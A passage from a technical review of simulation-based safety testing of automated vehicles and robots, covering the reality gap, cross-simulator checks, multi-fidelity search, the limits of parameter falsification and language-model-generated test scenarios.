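Star discrepancy measures how evenly the tests are spread, with zero meaning perfectly even. Each box that starts at the lower end of every parameter's range contains some share of the tests and some share of the space's volume. The star discrepancy is the largest difference between these two shares over all such boxes. If 60 of 100 tests use a gap below 16 metres, the lowest 20% of the range, the discrepancy is at least 0.4.

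An effective search scores badly on this measure because it concentrates its tests where failures seem near. Coverage is therefore more useful for judging a search that found no failures. Methods that build runs step by step can instead measure how well they cover the simulated states, but many combinations of position and speed are physically unreachable, so the score may never approach 1. A common remedy is to stop when more tests barely raise the score.

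### Errors in the disturbance model

In the normal example, suppose the real disturbance has a standard deviation of 1.1 instead of 1. The failure probability is then 0.00014, more than four times the estimate. More simulations would only give a more precise estimate of the wrong probability. Rare failures depend on the extremes of the disturbance model, where data are scarcest, so this error can easily exceed the 10% error the tester aimed for.

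The aircraft study has a known error of this kind. Its simulator left out the traffic alerts that real pilots receive well before the first instruction to climb or descend. These alerts make a sudden dive towards the other plane less likely, so the study overestimated the probability of near misses involving such dives.

Traffic models learned from ordinary driving have the opposite problem, because they contain few of the mistakes that cause crashes. *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part I* (2026) adds human errors to the simulated drivers and adjusts the probability of each error until the simulated frequencies of different crash types come closer to those in crash data. It assumes that doubling how often an error occurs doubles the crashes it causes. That seems reasonable for isolated mistakes, but less so for crashes in which two drivers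 make mistakes at once.

*Towards Full-Scenario Safety Evaluation of Automated Vehicles* (2025) ignores how likely each scenario is and measures how much of the scenario space is dangerous, much as Part-X estimates the share of inputs that fail. It argues that comparisons of highly automated cars come out approximately the same with or without the probabilities. That can't hold for every pair of cars, since a car that fails in a few common situations may crash more often than one that fails in many rare ones. The dangerous share also depends on the parameter ranges the tester picked. If every dangerous cut-in has a gap below 60 metres, extending the range of gaps from 5–60 to 5–115 metres halves the share without any change to the car.

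## Checking whether a simulated failure would happen in reality

Even with an accurate disturbance model, a simulated failure rate describes only the simulated system. The reality gap is the difference between how a system behaves in simulation and in the physical world. It can mislead testers in two ways, which Lambertenghi, Weissl and colleagues (2026) call false alarms and false confidence in *The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing*. In a false alarm, a simulated failure doesn't happen in reality, and engineers waste time on it. False confidence occurs when the simulator misses a real failure, which can put a dangerous machine on the road.

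The most direct check is to repeat some of the simulated tests with the real machine.

### The hesitating pedestrian on a test track

Fremont and colleagues checked this for their junction with the hesitating pedestrian. They had used hundreds of gigabytes of laser-scanner, camera and location data to model the simulated junction on a real one at GoMentum Station, a test site in California. They chose seven of their 1,294 simulated tests to repeat on the track: two that had failed, three that had passed but were close to failing ones, and two that had passed and were surrounded only by passing tests. Both failing tests came from the main cluster of failures, because the track equipment couldn't easily reproduce the others.

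The test car was a Lincoln MKZ running Apollo. A motor pulled a platform carrying a pedestrian dummy across the road. The platform had no suitable automatic trigger, so someone started a countdown when the car set off and released the dummy when the countdown ended. About eight people needed half a day for setup and another half-day for around 25 runs, at 10 to 15 minutes each. At that pace, repeating all 1,294 tests once would take more than 200 hours.

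The table shows the smallest distance in metres between the centre of the car and the pedestrian. A run fails if this distance is 2.5 metres or less.

| Test | In simulation | In each track run |
|---|---|---|
| Failing, 10.54-second start | 2.23 | 2.06 (collision), 2.24, 4.02, 6.19 |
| Failing, 11.53-second start | 1.91 | 1.58, 2.24, 2.44, 3.24 |
| Close to failing, 8.50-second start | 4.05 | 7.20, 7.89 |
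| Close to failing, 8.77-second start | 4.78 | 3.40, 8.01, 8.05, 8.48, 14.38 |
| Close to failing, 9.97-second start | 5.85 | 1.94, 5.73, 6.36 |
| Safe, 7.64-second start | 5.45 | 2.79, 7.85, 8.50 |
| Safe, 8.39-second start | 5.95 | 6.36, 9.00 |

Eight track runs repeated tests that had failed in simulation, and five of them were unsafe, including one collision. Another 15 runs repeated tests that had passed, and 14 of them were safe. The other was a near miss at 1.94 metres, whereas the simulated car had stayed 5.85 metres away. The distance also varied widely between runs of the same test, in one case from 3.40 to 14.38 metres. Even a test that the researchers had picked as comfortably safe came within 0.29 metres of failing.

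The researchers attributed the near miss and three of the other five unsafe runs to planning. They diagnosed only the track runs, so a test that failed both in simulation and on the track may have failed for different reasons in each.

### What 23 runs can support

If the simulated result had no bearing on the track result, a split at least this uneven would occur less than 1% of the time. But that calculation treats the 23 runs as independent, and they come from only seven tests. Both tests that failed in simulation produced an unsafe run on the track, as did one of the five that passed. If we count tests instead of runs, chance alone would produce that pattern about one time in seven.

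The rates are also imprecise. Even if the runs were independent, the 95% confidence interval for the share of unsafe runs would be 24% to 91% for the failing tests. For the passing tests, the upper limit would be 32%.

Both failing tests led to unsafe runs with a real car, so neither was purely a product of the simulator. Both also had at least one safe run, so a single safe run on the track doesn't prove a simulated failure false. But we can't tell from this experiment what share of simulated failures would happen in reality, especially among those outside the main cluster, which nobody tried on the track.

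### Where the differences come from

The manual release of the dummy was one likely source of error. To remove it, the researchers took four track runs with accurate position data, worked out how the dummy had moved, and simulated each run five times with the dummy moving the same way. They then measured the largest mismatch between two paths, counting one metre or one second as 1. This mismatch averaged 5 to 11 between track and simulation, and 1 to 4 between the five identical simulations. As a rough guide, a simulated pass is certain to carry over only if its safety margin exceeds the mismatch. The largest margin in the seven tests was 3.45 metres, which is smaller than the average mismatch between track and simulation.

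Some of the remaining gap probably comes from sensor rendering, because small errors in the simulated camera images and laser returns can change what Apollo's neural networks detect. Fremont and colleagues list a sparser simulated laser scan as one possible cause. Researchers have studied this source of the gap the most. Lambertenghi and colleagues reviewed 235 studies of the reality gap in driving and found 84 that dealt mainly with perception. Some of these studies use generative models to make simulated images look more like camera footage.

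Vehicle dynamics differ too. The simulated car turned more sharply than the real one, perhaps because the simulator handled a slight uphill slope poorly. The review found 21 studies that focused on how vehicles respond to steering, braking and throttle.

The simulated behaviour of other road users is harder to check, even on a track. The dummy followed a script just as the simulated pedestrian did, so the experiment couldn't show how a real person would react to a car that kept inching forward. Only 15 of the reviewed studies focused solely on the behaviour of other road users, although many more dealt with the realism of traffic in some form.

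Timing is a less visible source of the reality gap. Driving software consists of many processes that exchange messages, and a message that arrives slightly late can change a decision. Apollo ran on different computers in the car and in the simulation. Five runs of the same simulation also gave different results, although the simulator was deterministic, so the variation must have come from Apollo or its connection to the simulator. Of the 179 studies in the review that try to reduce the reality gap, only two model the delays of computing hardware.

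Reducing one of these differences may not make test results more accurate. Lambertenghi and colleagues point out that better images may leave the car's behaviour unchanged, while a small timing error can turn a pass into a failure if the car brakes at the last moment. Yet only 34 of the 235 studies reported safety outcomes such as collisions. The review calls for more experiments that run the same tests in simulation and in reality and count all four combinations of pass and fail, as the track study allows.

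### Flaky tests and agreement between simulators

Testing most counterexamples on a track is too expensive, so testers first try to remove doubtful ones by computer. The simplest check is to rerun each counterexample unchanged. A test is flaky if it sometimes passes and sometimes fails when repeated this way.

A stricter check is to repeat the test in another simulator. Sorokin, Biagiola and Stocco (2025), in *Simulator Ensembles for Trustworthy Autonomous Driving Systems Testing*, describe a 70-metre road with three bends on which the same lane-keeping system stayed in its lane in one simulator but left it in two others. Their search method, MultiSim, therefore runs every candidate road in two simulators. It looks for roads that take the car far from the centre of its lane in both, and favours those on which the two simulators give similar results.

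The researchers tested three lane-keeping systems with three simulators: BeamNG, Udacity and Donkey. They counted a failure as valid only if it also occurred in all five repeat runs in the simulators that the search had not used. On average, 70% of the MultiSim failures they checked were valid, compared with 47% of those from searches in a single simulator. An earlier method, which searches in two simulators separately and then combines the results, reached 65%.

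Much of MultiSim's lead over a single simulator may come from how the study counts confirmed failures. A failure found by MultiSim has already occurred in two simulators and has to recur in one more, while a failure found by a single simulator has to recur in two more. If each additional simulator independently confirmed 70% of failures, two would confirm 49%, which is close to the 47% observed. MultiSim saves engineers from examining many failures that occur in only one simulator, but it has to run each road twice.

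Requiring five failures out of five can also rule out tests that usually fail. A test that fails 90% of the time has only a 59% chance of failing all five runs. At GoMentum, the test that led to the collision was unsafe in only two of its four track runs. If its simulated runs had varied as much, this rule would have discarded it. For a dangerous failure, it makes more sense to record how often it recurs than to discard it after one safe run.

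Agreement between simulators is also limited evidence that a failure would happen in reality, because simulators can share the same mistakes. Udacity and Donkey both run on the Unity game engine and treat the car as a rigid body. The study included no physical car, so a failure it counts as valid is one that doesn't depend on which of the three simulators is used. Lambertenghi and colleagues likewise warn that the reported benefits of combining simulators don't establish that simulated results agree with physical ones.

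### Cheap simulators before costly ones

Detailed simulators are slow, so many testers search for failures in a simpler one and save the detailed one for promising cases. But a failure in the simpler simulator may need slightly different disturbances to occur in the detailed one, or may not occur there at all.

Koren, Nassar and Kochenderfer (2021), in *Finding Failures in High-Fidelity Simulation using Adaptive Stress Testing*, addressed this with the backward algorithm:

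1. Find a failure in the cheap simulator with adaptive stress testing.
2. Start the costly simulator from a point near the end of that run, and train a policy to choose disturbances that lead to a failure from there.
3. Once it causes a failure, move the starting point earlier and train again, until the policy can cause a failure from the beginning of the run.

If the program moves the starting point back five times in a row without finding a failure, it rejects the original failure as a false alarm. Most early attempts cover only the last moments of a run, so rejecting a false alarm often takes little computation.

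In one comparison, a car approached a pedestrian crossing. The low-fidelity simulator advanced in steps of half a second and the high-fidelity one in steps of a tenth. Searching directly in the high-fidelity simulator took 44,800 steps to find a failure, while the backward algorithm took 19,760, or 44.1% as many. It took 15,230 when it also reused the policy from the low-fidelity simulator. In two other comparisons, reusing the policy cut the number of high-fidelity steps to 6.1% of what direct search needed. This reduction is useful only if low-fidelity steps take much less computation, since the first stage used between 25,600 and 112,000 of them. The researchers created the differences between the simulators themselves, for example by rounding every value in the low-fidelity one to one decimal place, so these results may not hold for two independently built simulators.

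*SAVME* (Schlichting, Boord and colleagues, 2023) adjusts the level of detail within one driving simulator. Its program controls 16 settings, including shadows, how far the camera can see and how many times a laser beam may bounce. It runs each test at full detail and at reduced detail, and learns which settings save time without changing the result. After training, it found failures up to 18 times faster than random testing at full detail. Part of that speedup came from learning which tests were likely to fail, rather than from reducing detail.

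In *SimFusion*, Sorokin, Dinler and colleagues (2026) choose a simulator separately for each test. They ran 592 scenarios in both a low-compute and a high-compute simulator, then trained a classifier to predict from a scenario's parameters whether the two would agree. During the search, a test runs in the low-compute simulator if the predicted chance of agreement is above 80%, and in the high-compute one otherwise. They then use the high-compute simulator to check any failure found in the low-compute one.

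The two simulators agreed on 78.5% of scenarios for one driving system, Autoware Mini, and 62.3% for the other, FrenetiX. Nearly all of this agreement was on passes, and they agreed on a failure in only 1.7% of all scenarios. According to the study's text, the simulators that take less compute missed failures more often than they raised false alarms, but the study's precision and recall figures imply the opposite.

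In the same amount of time, SimFusion found 2.1 times as many confirmed failures as a search that used only the slower simulator, while running that simulator 31% less often. The researchers credit the classifier, but their own comparison suggests it accounts for a small part of the gain. SimFusion found 17% more failures than a search that chose the simulator at random for Autoware Mini, and 22% more for FrenetiX. For FrenetiX, that implies about 36 failures per search with random choice, compared with 44 for SimFusion and 16 with the slower simulator alone.

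The savings come with some false passes. When the researchers repeated a sample of tests that had passed in the less compute-intensive simulator in the more intensive one, 20% failed in an emergency-braking scenario and 16% failed for FrenetiX. A tester who uses SimFusion to look for faults may accept that, but should not treat its passes as evidence of safety.

All three methods save computing time before a physical test, but they can't replace the test because they assume the most detailed simulator matches reality.

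### Failures that the simulator cannot show

Repeating counterexamples in another simulator or on a track reduces false alarms, but it doesn't find failures that never occurred in simulation. *A Corroborative Approach to Verification and Validation of Human–Robot Teams* (Webster, Western and colleagues, 2016) reports both false alarms and missed failures for a robot that hands an object to a person. The robot should let go only when its sensors indicate that the person is looking at the object, has a hand on it and is pulling. One requirement was that at least 95% of handovers succeed.

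The researchers began with a mathematical model of the task, which gave a success rate of almost 100% but didn't account for the robot dropping the object. In simulation, 80 of 100 handovers succeeded, and dropping was the main problem, with a rate of 20%. When the real robot picked up and carried the object 100 times, it dropped it only three times, so most of the simulated drops were false alarms.

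Ten volunteers then each took an object from the real robot ten times, and 88 of the 100 handovers succeeded. Only two of the 12 failures were drops. In seven, the robot didn't register the person's pull, because the person pulled more gently than in the other handovers. In three, the motion-tracking system lost track of the object. Neither sensing failure had appeared in the simulation. A tester who compared only the success rates, 80% in simulation and 88% in reality, might have judged the simulator fairly accurate, although it missed the causes of ten of the 12 real failures.

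The researchers then corrected the simulator. They replaced placeholder values for the object's weight and materials, made the tracker lose the object in 3.1% of readings, and lowered the weakest simulated pull from 5 newtons to 1. In 500 new simulations, 87.8% of handovers succeeded. This close match to the real results is weak evidence that the simulator could predict results for new people, because the researchers had adjusted it to fit the same 100 handovers. The match was also less close for individual causes of failure. For example, tracking failures occurred in 4.2% of simulated handovers and 3.1% of real ones.

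The corrected simulator still left another requirement untested, which limits the speed of the robot's hand when it is within 10 centimetres of a person. The hand never came that close in the 500 simulations, but it did in 90 handovers with the volunteers.

The simulation also revealed a possible fault that had not appeared in the physical tests. In one of the 500 runs, the control software crashed because it couldn't handle a delay in the motion-planning program. The load of running the simulation may have caused the delay, but the physical tests don't rule the fault out. If it occurs once in 500 handovers, there is an 82% chance that it won't appear in 100 handovers with the real robot. Webster and colleagues therefore kept the simulated crash rate in their later estimates.

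### Using a few physical runs to correct predictions

When physical runs are scarce, it makes sense to use some of them to test conditions that passed in simulation, since the real system may still fail there. Parashar, Garg and colleagues (2024), in *Failure Prediction from Limited Hardware Demonstrations*, did this with a robot arm that pushes a T-shaped block to a target. They first simulated 900 starting positions of the block at several levels of noise. They then ran the real arm from ten positions that had passed in simulation and from which the block travelled widely. A Gaussian process combined these results with the simulated failures to predict the risk of failure at every position. The program then chose ten more positions one at a time, each predicted to be safe and far from those already tried, and updated its predictions after each run.

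The researchers tested two models on 20 new runs from random positions, nine of which failed. The model trained only on simulation predicted one of the nine failures, and the corrected model predicted eight. On the 11 safe runs, the corrected model raised two false alarms and the simulation-only model raised one. The simulator ignored the limits of the arm's reach, so it couldn't show the failures that those limits caused.

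The same method, using 30 physical runs of a small race car, raised the share of real failures predicted from 36% to 100%, with no false alarms. The simulation had left out the car's sideways sliding at high speed, so the real car failed at much lower speeds than the simulation predicted.

These are large improvements from a few dozen runs, though each test set contained only 20 runs. Parashar and colleagues also didn't compare their chosen physical runs with the same number of random ones, so the results don't show how much the selection contributed. The method requires letting the real machine fail, which is acceptable for an arm pushing a block but not for a car among pedestrians. Each model predicts from only two numbers (the block's position in two directions, or the width of the car's path and its target speed), so it can't identify a failure that depends on something else, such as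 a patch of the table with more friction.

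## Why a search over parameters misses semantic failures

Like the models of the robot arm and the race car, a falsification search is limited to the quantities that someone chose for it. Gupta and colleagues criticize this limit and also object that people still have to find the causes by hand. They accept that falsification is effective at identifying the environmental parameters behind a breakdown under controlled conditions.

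They cite seven earlier studies as evidence, but none of their own experiments includes a falsification search, so they don't measure how many failures such a search misses or how much manual work it leaves. Three of those studies show that the complaint is partly fair and partly overstated.

### What the cited studies did

In *Systematic Testing of Convolutional Neural Networks for Autonomous Driving*, Dreossi, Ghosh and colleagues (2017) looked for blind spots in SqueezeDet and Yolo, two neural networks that detect objects such as cars in images. They placed a Honda Civic on a picture of a country road and generated 1,000 versions with the car in different positions. SqueezeDet did badly when the car was in one area on the right of the road, and Yolo did badly when it was on the far left. The study maps these areas but doesn't explain them, and Gupta and colleagues object to this. It is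 an odd example of falsification because it uses still images and involves no driving.

In *A Scenario-Based Platform for Testing Autonomous Vehicle Behavior Prediction Models in Simulation* (2021), Indaheng, Kim and colleagues tested LaneGCN, a neural network that predicts where nearby vehicles will go. They wrote 25 traffic situations as Scenic programs and tested the network on five of them. The share of runs that were counterexamples ranged from 2.5% to 51%. It was highest in the two situations where an oncoming vehicle turned left across an intersection, and they speculate that more complex manoeuvres are harder to predict. Complexity can't be the whole explanation, because the oncoming vehicles in the other three situations drove straight on or changed lanes once, yet one situation had a rate of 24% and the other two had rates of about 3%, and someone would have to examine the runs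 to find out why.

The complaint applies less to VerifAI, the falsification tool from the junction study. *VERIFAI* (Dreossi, Fremont and colleagues, 2019) describes a test in which a car has to steer around traffic cones and a broken-down vehicle. The search could change the position and direction of every object, the colour of the broken-down vehicle, and the tested car's speed and reaction time. It found that the car's neural network failed to detect the cones when the vehicle behind them was orange, so the car changed lanes too late and crashed. An engineer can understand that result with little further inspection, but the search could find it only because someone had made colour a parameter.

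### The argument in four premises

The reasoning behind the complaint has four premises:

1. A search can only return points in the parameter space that the tester gives it.
2. People decide in advance which objects, rules and scenario templates that space contains.
3. The test oracle recognises only violations of requirements that someone has stated.
4. A counterexample consists of input values and the resulting run, with no reason attached.

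These premises are hard to dispute because they follow from the definition of falsification. The coverage measures that Corso and colleagues describe don't help, since they show how well the tests fill the space the tester chose. The premises don't establish how many important failures lie outside the spaces and requirements that testers use in practice, and none of the three studies measures this.

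Some failures can't occur in the tests at all. *The Role of Road Features and Vehicle Dynamics* (Crespo-Rodriguez, Birchler and colleagues, 2026) analyses tests from a collection of more than 32,000 simulated drives by a lane-keeping system. The test roads come from a competition whose rules require one continuous road that never crosses itself. None of the drives therefore includes an intersection, and adding more drives of the same kind wouldn't reveal how the system handles one.

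Other failures occur, but the oracle passes them. In the same collection, a drive fails only if the car leaves its lane, so a car that takes a bend dangerously fast but stays in its lane passes. Rules that filter out unfair tests can have the same effect. *Dynasto* (Humeniuk, Hamdaqa and colleagues, 2026) searches for collisions between a tested car and one other car on a simulated motorway. To avoid blaming the tested car for the other car's recklessness, it discards any collision in which the other car was behind the tested car in the same lane and accelerating. The collision is therefore discarded even if the tested car caused it by braking hard for no reason.

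Finally, a search can find failures that nobody understands, like the blind spots of SqueezeDet and Yolo. Searching a larger parameter space or using a better requirement wouldn't explain them.

### A hypothetical test with a school bus

Suppose a tester wants to know how well a self-driving car passes a stopped vehicle on a two-lane road. The parameters are the width of the gap beside the vehicle (2.5 to 4 metres), the car's approach speed (5 to 15 metres per second) and the visibility (50 to 300 metres). The requirement is that the car stays at least half a metre from everything around it:

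$$\Box\,(d \ge 0.5)$$

The search finds that the car passes too close when the gap is narrow and visibility is poor. An engineer fixes the fault, and the next 10,000 runs pass.

On a real American road, the stopped vehicle may be a school bus with its stop arm, a folding stop sign, extended while children get on or off. The car then has to stop, however wide the gap is. The search varies only gap, speed and visibility, so none of the 10,000 runs includes a school bus, and they are no evidence about this situation. Robotaxis have driven past stopped school buses, which led to a recall.

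The tester now adds two parameters, the type of vehicle (van, lorry or school bus) and whether a bus has its stop arm out. Someone also has to build a simulated bus whose arm and flashing lights look right to the car's cameras. The search soon tries a bus with its arm out. The car slows down and passes the bus with a metre to spare. Passing is illegal, but the run gets a robustness of 0.5 and counts as a success because the requirement covers only distance.

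So the tester adds a second requirement:

$$\Box\,(\text{arm out} \rightarrow \neg\,\text{passing})$$

The search now reports a failure involving a school bus with its stop arm out, at a gap of 3.1 metres, a speed of 9 metres per second and a visibility of 140 metres. These values don't show whether the car failed to detect the arm or detected it but had no rule to stop for it. If the rule is missing, training the car to detect stop arms better won't help.

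By this stage the search has contributed little, because whoever added the bus, the arm and the rule already suspected the failure and could have confirmed it with a single run. The search becomes useful again once the car normally stops for school buses. It can then look for conditions in which the car fails to stop, such as when a parked van hides part of the arm.

### Sorting counterexamples into groups

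A search that continues after its first failure can return hundreds more, so testers group them before looking for causes. With two or three parameters, a plot may be enough. Fremont and colleagues plotted the junction tests by the pedestrian's start time and walking distance, and saw one main cluster of failures and a few others at late start times. With more parameters, testers can use several methods:

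- Clustering puts failures with similar parameter values, or similar runs, in the same group.
- Principal component analysis combines parameters that vary together among the failures. If the failing cut-ins with larger gaps also have harder braking, it can merge gap and braking into one number.
- A decision tree looks for yes-or-no questions that separate failures from passes, such as "Is the gap under 15 metres?" followed by "Does the other car brake harder than 3 metres per second squared?"
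- Instance space analysis selects the features most closely related to the outcome and uses them to place every test on a two-dimensional map, where the failures may fill one area.

VerifAI can do the first two automatically. For parameters with no natural order, such as colour, it lists the values that are most common among the failures. Sorokin and colleagues suggest using decision trees to work out why a road causes a failure in one simulator but not in another.

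Humeniuk and colleagues cluster failing runs by what happened in them. Their program turns each run into a sequence of events, such as a cut-in followed by braking, links it to the most similar runs, and looks for groups of runs with many links among them. This reduced about 200 failures per driving controller to about 12 patterns. A sequence of events is easier to interpret than a range of speeds. But the events come from a list the researchers drew up, and they still had to analyse the groups by hand to find the controllers' weaknesses.

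Crespo-Rodriguez and colleagues applied instance space analysis to 6,122 of the lane-keeping drives, half of which ended in a lane departure. They used features of the road, such as how sharply it bends, and features of the car's behaviour. Models that used both kinds predicted the outcome better than models that used only one. One aim was to predict which tests would fail without running them, but the behaviour features exist only once a test is under way. They may also be symptoms of the failure, since a car that is leaving its lane may steer hard to get back, whatever made it leave.

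### From a region to a cause

All these methods can show where failures lie in the parameter space, but finding the cause may take much more work, as a study of an aircraft shows. *Formal Analysis and Redesign of a Neural Network-Based Aircraft Taxiing System* (Fremont, Chiu and colleagues, 2020) tested TaxiNet, an experimental Boeing system that steers a plane along a runway. A neural network estimates the plane's position from a camera on the right wing, and a handwritten controller steers the plane. The tests varied the plane's starting position and direction, time of day, cloud type and amount of rain. The plane started up to 8 metres from the centreline and had to be within 1.5 metres of it after ten seconds, then stay there. It did so in only 55% of about 4,000 random runs, and in 9% it left the runway.

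Plots of the results showed several regions with many failures. One was the early morning, where the researchers attributed the failures to dim light. Another was around 1,350 to 1,500 metres along the runway, where a second runway crosses it and hides the markings. TaxiNet also did badly between 2 and 3 p.m. under a clear sky, which was puzzling because the runway was bright and easy to see, and the system did very well at noon.

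The researchers compared camera images from different times of day and noticed that the plane's own shadow enters the picture shortly after noon and moves across it during the afternoon. Clouds make the shadow much fainter. To test whether the shadow caused the large swings in afternoon performance, they ran the clear-sky tests twice, once as usual and once with shadows switched off in the simulator. The swings disappeared without shadows.

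"Clear sky, 2 to 3 p.m." describes the failures on this runway. On a runway that points in another direction, the shadow would cross the picture at different times, so the same cause would produce failures in a different region. Grouping failures by parameter can also point to the wrong parameter. The tests allowed rain only with certain types of cloud, so if rain alone had caused failures, a plot by cloud type would also have shown a difference. One region can also contain several causes, as at the junction, where repeated track runs of the same test went wrong in different ways.

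To find out which part of TaxiNet was at fault, the researchers replaced the neural network's estimates with the plane's true position and reran the failing tests. Every run then met the requirement, so the fault was in the network, not the controller. A similar substitution would show which part of the car's software is at fault in the school bus case. If the car still passes the bus after the tester tells its planning software that the stop arm is out, better detection won't fix the problem.

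However, engineers don't always need to know the cause. The TaxiNet researchers retrained the network on new images from the full range of conditions, without singling out shadows. The plane then met the requirement in 82% of runs, and its performance no longer depended on the time of day or the clouds. The crossing runway remained a problem, so they generated extra training images from that stretch, which required knowing only the region where the failures occurred.

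Programs can do some of the diagnosis, so the complaint about manual inspection is partly out of date. *From Ambiguous Tickets to Ranked Hypotheses* (2026) describes ROCAS, a tool that reruns a failing scenario while changing software and physical parameters to narrow down the cause. Another tool, DiaVio, diagnoses safety violations from simulated tests. Both need a scenario they can replay. A falsification search supplies one with every counterexample, whereas a recording from a real road would first have to be rebuilt in a simulator. But a program that tests causes by changing parameters could have identified the shadow as the cause only if it could switch shadows off.

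### Finding the same fault again and again

Many counterexamples may come from very few faults. *BehAVExplor* (Cheng, Zhou and Xie, 2023) points out that searches that look only for violations can return many redundant ones, which adds to the work of analysing the failures. *Neural Network Guided Evolutionary Fuzzing for Finding Traffic Violations of Autonomous Vehicles* (2021) gives the example of a search that can produce endless "different" versions of the same crash by moving a pedestrian who is nowhere near it.

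That study addresses this by counting two violations as distinct only if at least a set percentage of the changeable values differ. This rule is easy to compute but has little to do with what caused the violations. With 20 changeable values and a threshold of 25%, moving five distant objects would make the same crash count twice. Two crashes with different causes but nearly the same values would count as one.

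Cheng and colleagues reward the search for making the tested car behave in new ways. A model learns to characterise the car's driving without human labels, and the search balances tests that produce unusual driving against tests that seem likely to cause a violation. This search found more diverse violations than earlier methods. Comparing behaviour is more useful than comparing parameter values, because moving a distant pedestrian changes the parameters but usually doesn't change how the car drives. But a car that overlooks a cyclist may brake late in one run and swerve in another, so counting behaviours can still overstate the number of faults.

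The same doubt applies to comparisons between search methods. For example, the collision counts for the tool Foresee don't show how many separate faults an engineer would have to fix.

### Can a semantic detail be a parameter?

Falsification can search over more than quantities such as speed and distance. Dreossi and colleagues call VerifAI's parameter space a "semantic feature space", and one of their examples includes the types of all the vehicles on the road. The orange vehicle behind the cones shows that such a search can work. A tester could add school buses in the same way, so a search over parameters can find some semantic failures.

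It is hard to know which details to add. Twenty yes-or-no details, such as whether a stop arm is out or a police officer is directing traffic, give more than a million combinations. Robustness may also be little help in choosing which combinations to test. It can show that a slightly smaller gap brings the car closer to a collision, but there are no small steps between a vehicle that isn't a school bus and one that is.

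### Simulators can produce situations that nobody planned

Corso and colleagues describe falsification as useful for discovering previously unknown failure modes, and the TaxiNet case supports this. Boeing had withheld details of the images it used to train the network, so the researchers couldn't design tests around known gaps in them. Shadows weren't among the search parameters, but the flight simulator drew them because the sun was out, so nobody had to think of them beforehand. A simulated scene can therefore contain much more than the parameter values that define it, and a more detailed simulator can produce more conditions that nobody anticipated.

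This is the best evidence against a strong version of the complaint, but it depended on the simulator's developers having already programmed shadows, and on the failure pushing the plane off the centreline, which the requirement covered. A detailed simulator can combine its contents in ways that nobody foresaw, but it can't show a school bus's stop arm if nobody modelled one. Even with the stop arm modelled, a requirement that covers only collisions would not count passing the bus at a safe distance as a failure.

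### Many real bugs need only a simple simulation

If most real failures depended on complicated surroundings, simulation would miss many of them. Timperley, Afzal and colleagues (2018), in *Crashing simulated planes is cheap*, expected to find this when they studied ArduPilot, open-source control software for drones, planes and ground vehicles. They went through more than 29,000 changes to its code and identified 228 that fixed bugs. For each one, they judged what it would take to trigger the bug:

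| Condition for triggering or observing the bug | Bugs out of 228 |
|---|---|
| Particular physical hardware | 10 |
| Several events at the same time | 13 |
| Environmental factors, such as wind or obstacles | 22 |
| A particular configuration of the software | 81 |

At least 183 of the 228 bugs (80%) need none of the first three conditions, and the number is higher if any bug falls under more than one. Timperley and colleagues also describe a 2017 study by Sotiropoulos and colleagues of 33 bugs in academic software for outdoor robot navigation. A low-fidelity simulation of the environment was enough to reproduce many of them.

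These results undermine the idea that robot bugs show up only in the field. They are weaker evidence that a search would have found the bugs, because reproducing a known bug is easier than discovering it. In one ArduPilot bug, a drone refuses to arm (enable its motors) after an operator has armed it twice and then disarmed it. Anyone who has read the developer's description can reproduce this with four commands. A search would have to try that sequence without knowing that it matters, and its oracle would need a rule that a drone should be armed after a command to arm. Timperley and colleagues used their own testing tool to demonstrate three of the bugs. For most of the others, they relied on the code changes and the developers' descriptions, and ran the faulty software only in some cases.

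The ArduPilot figures also support two of the premises. A search that varied only the weather and the terrain, with the software in its usual configuration, could miss the 81 bugs that need a particular configuration. Only six of the 228 bugs crashed the program or seemed likely to. The researchers classed 205 as changes in the vehicle's behaviour. An oracle can detect these only if someone has stated how the vehicle should behave.

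The sample favours simple bugs because it contains only those that someone had noticed and fixed, and the researchers acknowledge that simple bugs may be easier to report and repair. They often couldn't tell whether a bug had first appeared in the field or in simulation. ArduPilot also has a relatively simple control loop, and the bugs they demonstrated were programming mistakes, such as a missing line that made a drone run a motor test after a parachute command. A car that drives past a school bus may contain no such mistake, because its code can work exactly as intended if no developer thought about stop arms.

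## Using language and video models to propose test situations

Several research groups use language models to turn traffic laws, driver's handbooks and other descriptions of driving into tests. They want to add kinds of situation that a tester might leave out of a simulation, such as encounters with school buses, which an American driver's handbook would cover. The contest tool GLLMPro, by contrast, only proposed values within a search space that people had already defined.

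*TARGET* (Deng, Yao and colleagues, 2023) is an early system of this sort. Writing a single lane-cutting scenario by hand takes about 260 lines of code. *TARGET* instead used a language model to translate traffic rules into short structured descriptions, and a program filled in the roads and coordinates. The resulting 217 tests exposed about 700 errors in four driving systems. The researchers traced some of these to Autoware missing stationary objects, MMFN miscalculating its own position, and LAV driving so cautiously that it stalled. In *ChatScene* (2024), the language model also wrote the descriptions of dangerous situations. The system then retrieved matching pieces of Scenic code and ran them in CARLA.

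### From a traffic law to a failed test

Liu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Based Semantic Modeling and Cooperative Evolutionary Fuzzing for Traffic Violation Scenario Generation*, describe a complete pipeline called SLaFE, which they used to test Apollo. Take the law that vehicles must not enter a crosswalk while a pedestrian is crossing:

1. A language model reads the law and lists what is present at the moment of a violation (the tested car, a pedestrian and a crosswalk), what each is doing, and which action is illegal.
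2. A second language model turns the list into conditions for a search: what the car is trying to do, where the violation happens, what other road users must be doing, where the car is relative to the crosswalk, and what the map must contain.
3. A program builds starting scenes that meet these conditions and runs Apollo in them.
4. A formula decides whether Apollo broke the law.
5. An evolutionary search changes the scenes and runs them again. It groups laws that concern the same place, such as the rules on red and yellow lights at a stop line, and searches for violations of them together.

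SLaFE made Apollo break all ten traffic laws in the experiment, taking 5.1 minutes per law on average. The best earlier tool, VioHawk, made it break nine and took 9.0 minutes, and no other tool made it break more than three. But the researchers had picked the laws, so none of the violations was an unforeseen kind of failure. The language models saved the researchers from formalising each law by hand.

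They also introduced a chance of mislabelling. For the crosswalk law, the study's combined formula reports a violation when

$$\text{a pedestrian is walking} \;\wedge\; \text{the car is on the crosswalk} \;\wedge\; v > \varepsilon,$$

where $v$ is the car's speed and $\varepsilon$ a small threshold. The law forbids entering the crosswalk. A car that was already on it when the pedestrian set off would break the formula by driving clear, which is what it should do.

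### Getting the generated code to run

SLaFE fills in a fixed list of conditions. A language model that writes scenario code directly can describe more, but the code often doesn't run. Gao, Miao and colleagues (2026) measured this in *Chat2Scenic* on 123 written scenarios from UN vehicle regulations, US crash data and a CARLA benchmark. Their system splits a description into the road layout, the tested car, each of the other objects, and any restrictions. It looks up similar existing Scenic code for each part, then writes the parts one at a time, using the earlier ones as context so that they fit together.

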